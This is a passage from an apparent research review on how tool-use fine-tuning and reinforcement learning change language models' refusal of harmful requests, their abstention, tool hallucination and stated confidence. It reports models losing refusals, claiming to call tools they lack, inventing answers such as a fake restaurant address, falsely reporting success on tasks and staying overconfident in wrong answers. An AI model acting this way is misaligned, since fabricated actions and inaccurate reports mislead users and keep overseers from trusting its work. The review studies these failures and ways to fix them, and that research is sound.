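Some findings agree with this. Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same on AgentHarm after Zhang and colleagues trained it on harmless tool data alone. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate hardly changed, and Qwen2.5's rose slightly on web tasks. Search agents that Yang and colleagues rewarded for answering factual questions also refused plain requests about as often as before. The large losses of refusal in both Llama agents, the GLM-4 coding agent and Gemini don't fit so well.

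One way to reconcile them is that tool data may contain hidden conflicts of another kind. A chat model asked to book a flight might reply "I can't browse the web". This is an abstention rather than a refusal, but it starts with the same words. Training the model to book the flight makes "I can't" less likely, which may also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Wang and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases, so their measure would count such abstentions too. Researchers could easily check this idea by running the starting model on the training tasks, counting how often it declines, and seeing whether models that decline more often lose more of their refusals after training.

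Fraser and colleagues' experiment on new and familiar answers fits all three explanations. They trained a model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions instead of the human-written ones, and the damage was much smaller. A model's own answers begin the way it already begins, require only small changes to its activations, and rarely replace a refusal with help. The result still suggests that what the examples teach matters more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. It also gives developers a reason to prefer tool-use examples written by the model they are training, though the same doubt about the starting models applies.

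### Whether the model has forgotten

A model that stops refusing has forgotten a learned behaviour in the technical sense, but it may still be able to recognise harm. Hahm and colleagues could still detect signs of harm in the fine-tuned agents' activations using a probe, and could restore refusal on web tasks without retraining. However, the probe may partly respond to alarming words, and a model can register the phrase "hacking tools" without representing the task as wrong.

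A model's harm signal can also persist while it writes a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took unfinished answers and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answers grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary words. This suggests that a model may hold information about harm without using it to choose the next word.

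Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that several models became safer again in later passes through the same harmless data, which is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning erases knowledge of harm. Maths problems can't teach a model what is harmful, so if the models really were refusing again, the knowledge must have survived. But they might instead have become worse at giving useful answers of any kind. Qi and colleagues suggested this in 2023 to explain why extra training didn't increase harm.

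New learning can make a neural network forget an old behaviour by changing the weights that behaviour needs. Forgetting is therefore compatible with the damage Asif and Mohammadi Amiri measured, although they reject general forgetting as a sufficient explanation because the damage affected particular directions. For most of the chat models and agents in these studies, though, it is more accurate to say that they still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts but stopped acting on the difference. Granite Guardian may be an exception, because its activations no longer distinguished the two. If the model was otherwise still working, it had forgotten the difference.

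## Experiments on invented tools and unanswerable questions

A model can refuse every harmful request and still claim to use a tool it doesn't have, or make up an answer to a question that has none. In both cases it should have abstained. Developers have seen similar faults in released models. OpenAI's o3 claimed actions it had not taken, and NVIDIA had to correct spurious tool calls. In several experiments, reinforcement learning (RL) made models abstain less and invent more. The reward seems to contribute more to this than the tool data, and it usually gives a model nothing for admitting that it can't do a task.

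### Requests for a tool that isn't there

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test around 296 tools, with two requests for each. In one, the user names the tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory, so the right response is always to say that the needed tool is missing.

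For example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called `get_restaurant_address`. The model replied that it had used the tool and that the address was 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. It counted a response as a hallucination if the tested model claimed to have the tool, called it, built a substitute or answered the question directly. The measure therefore includes made-up answers that mention no tool. Yin and colleagues checked some of the judgements by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but give no error rate.

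### Tool training with and without written reasoning

Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that each require several tools. They trained one version to write out its reasoning before acting and another to call tools directly. The data, reward and settings were otherwise the same.

| Training | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Score on SynTool |
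|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The version trained with reasoning became only slightly worse at following instructions. Its scores on two tests of that ability fell by 2.6 and 1.4 points. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which test tool use over a longer conversation, rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

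Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is most closely linked to the reasoning step, rather than to RL in general. But the version without reasoning also learned much less, which could explain part of the gap. Its score rose by 0.06, and its hallucination rate with no tool rose by about 7 points. With reasoning, the score rose by 0.23. At the same ratio, that gain would have raised the hallucination rate to about 60%. The measured rate was 90%, so extra learning probably isn't the whole explanation. With an irrelevant tool, the same calculation gives 89%, close to the measured 100%.

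The test with no tools is also better controlled, because every model got the same one-line system prompt. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt included the instruction that models "need to" call functions, and reasoning models got a different version from the others.

Reasoning at test time seems to affect hallucination less than training with reasoning does, at least when there is no tool. Switching on Qwen3-8B's optional thinking mode raised the hallucination rate with no tool from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, both rates rose by about 4 percentage points.

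Yin and colleagues also compared several chat models with reasoning models from the same family. The reasoning model did worse in every pair, though often only slightly. With no tool, the rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and 1.0% for the chat version of Kimi-K2 and 4.4% for the reasoning version. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment.

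### Why training on maths also raised the rate

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no tools. Hallucination rose steadily on both tests as the model got better at maths.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, offers a simple explanation. Every training problem has a numerical answer, and only the right number earns a reward, so the model learns to always answer. This habit carries over to requests where it should say that it can't help. The test makes the effect easy to see because it counts simply answering the question as a hallucination.

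This result means that the effect does not require tool data. SynTool may have caused such a large rise for a similar reason. All its tasks can be solved with the tools provided, so an agent trained on them never sees a case where it should say that a tool is missing.

The result doesn't show that tool data add nothing. Maths training could serve as the control for tool training, but Yin and colleagues plot the rates after maths training without giving the numbers, and they don't match the two runs for this comparison.

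They also looked for a cause inside the model by measuring how similar its activations were before and after training (1 means identical). After maths training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests, which suggests that maths training disturbs how the model processes tool requests. In the tool-trained model, similarity fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the early layers for both kinds of input, yet the model hallucinated on nine out of ten requests with no tool. A large shift specific to tool requests therefore can't be necessary for hallucination.

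### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.05 on average:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0 = 0.05$$

Saying "I don't know" always earns 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that, under right-or-wrong grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining if each question has a finite number of possible answers and at least one would get full marks. At least one answer must then have a chance above zero of being right. Common benchmarks create the same incentive. Ravikumar points out that on a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average and abstaining scores 0.

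GRPO amplifies this difference. If only one of 16 attempts at a question is right, that lucky guess gets a score of about +3.9. Every other attempt gets −0.26, whether it was a wrong guess or an honest "I don't know". If no attempt is right, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal, so a model that always guesses isn't pushed to stop.

One way to change the incentive is to give the model a reward *a* for abstaining, which makes abstaining better whenever its chance of being right is below *a*. Penalizing wrong answers has a similar effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining scores 0, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

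The arithmetic shows which behaviour the reward favours, but not how much of the observed rise the reward caused. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and reports and rated the idea that rewards favour answering as supported but not yet decisively tested. A decisive test would train copies of one model with different rewards, keep everything else the same and repeat each run with several random seeds. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 58 sources for evidence that a single change improves reasoning while making a model less reliable about facts, but none established this under matched conditions.

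### Training data with reasons not to call a tool

Tool training with written reasoning doesn't always make models worse at recognising when the tool they need is missing. *ToolRL* (2025) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 4,000 examples from three public collections. The table shows how often each version correctly made no call on BFCL's "irrelevance" questions, where none of the tools fits.

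| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|
| None | 62.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 400 examples | 8.1% |
| SFT, 4,000 examples | 72.3% |
| PPO | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 76.7% |

The 7B model's 8.1% is probably real, because the model still reached only 14.2% when GRPO followed the small SFT run. It may look like a misprint because the 3B model has the same figure and the two models' results also match on five other measures.

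GRPO didn't help every model. The rate rose from 56.0% to 84.9% for the 3B Qwen model but fell from 66.1% to 62.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. It also fell from 82.5% to 56.4% for the 1.5B Qwen model, which could barely call tools before training and so had little chance to call the wrong one.

Differences in training and scoring could explain why these results differ from those of Yin and colleagues. Half of the training examples in *ToolRL* came from ToolACE, which includes requests that the model should answer directly, while SynTool rewards only tasks that need tools. When the *ToolRL* model was given only an irrelevant tool and a question about the slope of a line, it answered correctly without using the tool. BFCL counts this as a success, but the test by Yin and colleagues would count any direct answer as a hallucination.

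The choice of examples seems to matter in SFT as well. *Hammer* added its 7,500 examples with a missing function after finding that models got worse at spotting irrelevant tools as they got better at calling functions. In *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026), which trained a small model to call tools in Tajik, accuracy on irrelevance questions in English fell from 62.1% to 31.0% after SFT. The likely cause is a filter that kept only conversations with at least one tool call, which removed 15,144 conversations from one source alone. The developers haven't tested this explanation by retraining the model with those conversations, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 29 questions.

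Adding examples without a tool call can also cause problems. Ross and colleagues found that simple instruction tuning on their data about when not to call tools could make a model too cautious. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the effect depends on why the model declines in the examples. Learning to decline when a tool was absent didn't teach their model to decline off-topic requests. Examples with tools that nearly fitted the request restored its original accuracy on irrelevance questions, but made it less likely to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions.

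Invented tool names may be easier to prevent. In *ToolRLA* (2026), they fell from about 8% of calls after SFT to under 1% after GRPO. The system listed every valid tool in the prompt and returned an error message with the valid names after a bad call. About 5% of the SFT examples showed the model recovering from such an error. The test can't show how much of the improvement came from GRPO. A model that uses only valid tool names can still choose the wrong tool or make up an answer.

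### Preference training and its cost

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce hallucination in the model they had trained with reasoning. The first, a prompt instruction not to use tools the model hadn't been given, lowered the hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5% when it had no tool, and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an irrelevant one.

The second repair was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the tool was missing, the preferred response was to admit this, and the rejected one was to make up a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred response was to use it, and the rejected one was to avoid the task. The pairs with an available tool were meant to stop the model from becoming passive.

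DPO lowered the hallucination rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, which removed a little over 60% of the rise from the original model on each test. But the score on SynTool fell from 0.45 to 0.34, so the model also lost about half of what it had gained from RL.

One DPO trial can't establish the fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability that Yin and colleagues describe. The trial applied the correction after the model had learned to act without the right tool, and other researchers have lost less capability by rewarding abstention during RL.

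### Unanswerable maths problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on maths problems and tested them on questions that have no answer. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Shi and colleagues call this reply a refusal, but it is an abstention in the sense used here.

After training, abstention fell in the worst cases by more than 80% relative to its starting rate, though most of the models abstained fairly rarely to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards.

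Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable. They had o3-mini rewrite ordinary problems, for example by deleting a key number or replacing the set of numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers". On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward of 1. The table compares training without and with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable maths | Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
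|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

After the fix, three of the models abstained far more often than they had before any RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 30%. The small maths model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

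The results on factual questions are harder to interpret because all of those questions were unanswerable, and all the accuracy tests used maths or science problems. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on those questions. Shi and colleagues also checked a sample of the rewritten training problems and found that about 13% were faulty, including some that still had an answer.

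The reward explains why the proportion of unanswerable problems matters. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable. If their share is q, and the model has a chance p of solving an answerable one, abstaining earns q on average and attempting an answer earns (1 − q)p. Abstaining is therefore better when

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

When 10% of problems are unanswerable, the model should abstain only when p is below 11%. With 30%, the threshold rises to 43%, and with 50% the model should always abstain. Real models can recognise some unanswerable problems, so they shouldn't always abstain, but a larger share of unanswerable problems still favours abstaining more. With 50% unanswerable problems, average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

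### The same fix in search agents

RL also makes search agents less likely to abstain. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version trained with GRPO to search, using a prompt that allowed both to answer "I don't know". Training reduced abstention from 18.75% to 3.65% of 80 questions and raised accuracy from 41.25% to 51.25%.

The trained model abstained on about 12 fewer questions, answered 8 more correctly and answered 4 more incorrectly. Additional right answers therefore matched most of the drop in abstentions, so abstaining less is not entirely harmful.

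Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added unanswerable questions to the training of search agents. They started some runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and others from a version that had first been trained on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, a stage called a cold start. The table shows the results on three sets of answerable questions.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Abstained, no cold start | Accuracy, no cold start | Abstained, cold start | Accuracy, cold start |
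|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

With 30% unanswerable questions, the agent without a cold start abstained on half of the test, and the agent with one abstained on almost none of it. GRPO likely explains the second result, because it can't reinforce a response that the model never produces. The cold start trained the agent on searches that ended in an answer, so it may hardly ever have abstained during RL. The agent without a cold start did abstain sometimes, and at 30% the reward favours abstaining on any question with less than a 43% chance of success.

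All the test questions had answers, so abstaining was useful only when the agent would otherwise have been wrong. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent with a cold start would still answer unanswerable questions.

A fixed reward for abstaining was no more reliable. Without a cold start, a reward of just 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to abstaining being easier than searching. GRPO's rescaling of rewards probably makes the problem worse. If 15 of 16 attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets a rescaled reward of about +3.9 whether its original reward was 0.05 or 1. With a cold start, a fixed reward of 0.2 made the agent abstain on 23.9% of questions and cut accuracy from 55.2% to 48.8%.

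### Rewards that depend on the question

Zhang and colleagues propose paying more for abstention on questions that the model is likely to get wrong. They first train an agent without any reward for abstaining and measure its success rate p on each training question. The basic reward for abstaining on that question is then

$$R_{\text{abstain}} = 1 - \max(p, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

A right answer still earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. γ, which Zhang and colleagues call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values reduce the reward for abstaining, to nothing at γ = 0, and so encourage the agent to keep trying.

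With γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, abstaining on a question with a 5% chance of success earns 0.45, compared with an expected 0.05 for an attempt. If the chance is 60%, abstaining earns only 0.10, compared with an expected 0.60 for an attempt. The two options earn the same when the chance of success is about 25%, or 50% when γ = 1.

A second term corrects the reward during training. The success rates give a target abstention rate for each batch of questions. The reward for abstaining falls, and can become negative, if the agent abstains more often than the target, and rises if it abstains less often. This stops the agent from drifting towards abstaining on every question, which happened with the fixed reward.

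With a cold start, precision (the share of attempted questions that the agent got right) rose from 0.559 to 0.662, while accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Per 1,000 questions, the agent gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. Both accuracy and precision were higher than with the fixed reward of 0.2. Without a cold start, precision rose from 0.500 to 0.591 and accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.459.

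The method needs an extra round of testing on the training questions, and developers have to choose γ by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues tested it on only one model, with questions answerable from Wikipedia.

Liu and colleagues found a similar balance with a simpler rule. Their reward gives 0.5 for abstaining only if none of the model's attempts at the question is right. They mostly switch off this abstention reward early in training so that the agent first learns to search. On a 3B model, precision rose from 45.1% to 52.9% and accuracy hardly changed, at 44.8%. When they gave 0.5 for abstaining on any question, the model abstained 53.1% of the time and accuracy dropped to 30.6%.

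To check whether the agents abstained on the right questions, Liu and colleagues gave the skipped questions to agents trained only to answer correctly. Those agents failed about three-quarters of the questions on all five attempts. They answered the rest correctly at least once, so the abstaining agents had skipped some questions that a similar agent could answer.

Both reward schemes deal with searches that fail to find an answer. Neither study tested requests that need a missing tool, so it isn't known whether an agent trained this way would also stop inventing restaurant addresses.

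## Experiments on stated confidence and factual honesty

A model that answers a question instead of abstaining can still be honest about how likely it is to be right. In experiments by Xuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning (RL) with a search tool made a small model more confident in its wrong answers, while RL with a code interpreter made it less confident in them. There is much less evidence on training with ordinary function-calling data.

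### Confidence in wrong answers, with search and with code

Xuan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct factual questions with a search tool and maths problems with a Python interpreter. The table shows the model's average confidence, from 0 to 1, on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions: answering directly, prompted to use the tool, and trained by RL to use it. The last two columns show the differences between neighbouring conditions.

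| Questions and tool | Direct | Prompted to use tool | After RL | Due to the tool | Due to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | +0.022 | +0.047 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | +0.052 | +0.056 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | −0.058 | −0.023 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | −0.053 | −0.047 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | −0.064 | −0.025 |

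Training moved confidence in the same direction as the tool did on all five sets. Training accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in confidence on Natural Questions and half of the rise on HotpotQA. With code, it accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in confidence. But RL without a search tool might also have raised confidence on factual questions, since a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing, and there was no control group to check this.

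The code results don't mean that the model became well calibrated. After training, it still gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.89. An average over wrong answers also can't show whether the model got better at judging its answers or just lowered its confidence on everything. AUROC can distinguish these cases because it measures the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. The trained code agent scored 0.622 on MATH-500 and only 0.489 on AIME 2024.

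Some of the early fall in confidence may have come from trouble with an unfamiliar tool. When Xuan and colleagues prompted the untrained model to use the interpreter, its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 63.4% to 48.6%. Such trouble can't explain why confidence fell further after training, when accuracy rose to 77.0%. The subject of the questions is another possible cause, because every search question was factual and every code question was mathematical.

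Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, also used RL to train models to search. Their results show how expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even as a model's confidence rises. On eight sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 37.0% and its ECE fell from 0.633 to 0.518. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence rose from about 0.77 to 0.89. The same calculation gives a rise from 0.81 to 0.85 for the instruction-tuned version and from 0.82 to 0.93 for Qwen3-4B.

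Part of this rise was justified because the models got more answers right, but they hardly improved at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.581 to 0.552 for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 0.644 for the instruction-tuned version, and rose from 0.645 to 0.660 for Qwen3-4B.

### Noisy evidence and exact feedback

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback that each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the model has evidence that something is wrong. A search engine returns pages for almost any query, and irrelevant pages often share words with the question. If a model looks up the architect of a little-known bridge and finds a page about another bridge of the same name, nothing in the result shows that the architect is the wrong one. The model may also treat the search itself as a sign that it has checked the answer.

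This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test. Researchers could hide the interpreter's error messages, or make the search tool report when it finds nothing relevant, and see whether confidence changes as predicted.

Exact feedback probably restrains confidence only about what it checks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks in business software, where a malformed request raised an error but a breach of company policy often did not. The agent almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong.

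Much larger models are overconfident about code too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 software tasks and then asked the same models to review the finished code. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of its attempts succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they lacked the feedback that is supposed to help.

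Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of success while the work was in progress. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and the drop was similar whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Lower confidence can therefore reduce overconfidence without making failures easier to identify.

### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

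Xuan and colleagues tried to correct the search agents' overconfidence by changing the reward. If q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, the new reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward, which is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

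Suppose both weights are 1 and the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90%, the reward is 1.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, for an average of 0.6 × 1.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.87. If it states 60%, the rewards are 1.84 and −0.36, and the average is 0.96. No other figure gives a higher average, so the model does best by honestly stating its chance of being right. This depends on the weights being equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, the best figure to state would be 75%.

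An earlier reward by Damani and colleagues gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right receives an average reward of p², compared with p + p² under the new reward. Raising the chance of success on a hard question from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the earlier reward but 0.13 to the new one, so the earlier reward gives much less incentive to improve on hard questions. This may be why training with the earlier reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 43.1% to 22.3%, while accuracy with the new reward was 45.5%.

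The new reward lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.528 to 0.303. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that the agents hadn't trained on, ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. It also fell for the two other search models and for the code agent, though the code agent's ECE on AIME 2024 remained high, at 0.573.

These agents may have learned to state almost always either 0% or 100% confidence, even when a figure like 60% would be more honest. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE and Brier score on Natural Questions were both 0.303, and the two measures nearly match in most of the other results with this reward. They match exactly when a model states only 0% or 100%, because both then equal the share of answers whose correctness it misjudged.

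Xu and colleagues tested both rewards on Qwen2.5-7B and found the opposite ranking. The new reward gave 33.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.300, compared with 36.7% and 0.188 for the earlier one. On Qwen3-4B, however, the earlier reward lost more accuracy. The better reward therefore seems to depend on the model and training settings.

Rescaling the ordinary RL agent's confidence after training gave Qwen2.5-7B an average ECE of 0.151, lower than with any of the special rewards. But the AUROC was 0.538, close to chance, so the rescaled confidence barely helped identify wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' reward gave an AUROC of 0.712 and an ECE of 0.178, with accuracy as good as after ordinary RL.

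The method asks for confidence twice, once after the last search and again after the answer. Before any calibration training, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.557 at the first point and 0.633 at the second, so writing an answer seems to make the model surer of it. The reward for each stated confidence is roughly that confidence if the answer is right and minus that amount if it is wrong, with confidence limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. A model with a 60% chance of being right would earn most by stating 90%. The reward therefore encourages the model to separate likely successes from likely failures, but not to state exact probabilities.

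*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a similar idea to longer tasks. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stated its chance of eventually finishing a simulated household chore, and the reward depended on how well this estimate matched the final outcome. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. AUROC in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that earned no reward for calibration. The agent mostly learned which chores it tended to fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore.

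### Honesty after training on questions and answers

Studies of general fine-tuning also provide evidence on honesty, but their data contain no tool calls. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, one of the question sets that Xuan and colleagues used for their search agents. The model became much less likely to admit that a question had no answer. After further training on "I don't know" examples, its honesty largely returned within 60 updates.

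They argue that the fine-tuned model still encoded which questions it couldn't answer and had only stopped expressing this. To check, they trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and it still worked well on the fine-tuned model.

The quick recovery is weaker evidence than the classifier, because a model can also learn within a few updates to answer "I don't know" to every question. The study's F1 measure combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are correct. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains scores 67%. Across five test sets, retraining on "I don't know" examples raised average F1 from 52% to 71%. But the gap between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened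 only from 31 to 33 points, so most of the gain came from abstaining more often on both kinds of question.

A second repair better supports the claim. Shi, Wang and colleagues restored selected neurons to their pre-fine-tuning values, with a small correction to fit the rest of the network. This widened the gap to 43 points and left accuracy on HotpotQA almost unchanged. The fine-tuned model must have retained some ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

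### New facts that interfere with old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model misstate facts it used to know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before training. This definition is narrower than the usual one and doesn't cover invented tools.

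In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it hadn't, then tested on other facts it had learned before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test facts first reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the fine-tuning data contained only previously learned facts, so learning the question-and-answer format didn't cause the drop.

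To find out why new facts do this damage, the researchers taught the model which countries fictional places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. After the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by at most 4 points at any scale. The model had learned both sets completely, so a simple shortage of storage can't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a new fact interferes with old ones that have similar internal representations. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model place Milan there too.

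Their remedy is self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the model as a teacher. They first train the model briefly on known facts, freeze a copy, and then continue with all the data while minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. D measures how far the model's next-token probabilities differ from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Penalising changes in the weights worked much less well.

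Self-distillation also helped when the training data were Alpaca's everyday instructions. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard training and 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. But standard training left accuracy only 2.6 points lower than before any fine-tuning, so ordinary instructions did much less harm than thousands of unfamiliar facts.

### A learning rate that depends on the loss

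Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, reduced forgetting by changing only the size of each update. Their method, FINCH, rests on a proof that the forgetting caused by one step has an upper limit roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. FINCH keeps that product steady by setting the learning rate as

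$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\text{recent average loss}}}$$

with a fixed maximum. At a loss of 4, the learning rate is half the base rate, and at a loss of 0.25 it is double. The model therefore takes small steps while the new material is unfamiliar and larger ones later.

The main test of honesty trained Qwen3-4B on profiles of 200 invented authors. The table shows changes from the model before training.

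| Measure | Standard SFT | FINCH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new profiles | 53.5% → 83.5% | 53.5% → 83.3% |
| TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions | −13.9 points | −2.6 points |
| HaluEval, which tests whether the model can spot an invented answer | −9.8 points | +3.3 points |
| Brier score of stated confidence (lower is better) | +14.7 points | +9.1 points |

FINCH prevented about four-fifths of the loss on TruthfulQA but less than two-fifths of the worsening in the Brier score. The model still answered nearly as many TruthfulQA questions correctly as before fine-tuning, so most of the remaining worsening probably came from its stated confidence becoming less accurate.

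The drop of 13.9 points is also the largest among the three kinds of training data in the study. LoRA, which many developers use for tool training, did no better than standard SFT on this test, lowering the TruthfulQA score by 16.4 points.

### How far the results apply to function calling

The losses of factual knowledge probably carry over only partly to tool training. Tool data contain made-up people, shops and companies, but the model can usually copy these details from the user's request or the tool's output instead of memorising them. Kaplan and colleagues and Prashant and colleagues, however, trained models to recall new facts without a source to copy from. Self-distillation and FINCH might still reduce other kinds of drift during tool training, but neither study tested them on tool calls.

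The loss of honesty after training on HotpotQA seems more relevant because HotpotQA has no examples of abstaining. Yin and colleagues found more invented answers after training on tool tasks that also lacked such examples.

The closest work on calibration in plain function calling is *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* by Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), who describe it as the first evaluation of its kind. They tested eight models with up to 12 billion parameters on the function-calling test BFCL, including requests that no available tool could serve. The probability a model assigned to its own call predicted the call's correctness with an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for a method that asked the model to judge its call. These probabilities therefore provide some useful information about a model's errors, but the study didn't compare models before and after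 tool training or test stated confidence percentages like those Xuan and colleagues asked their agents for.

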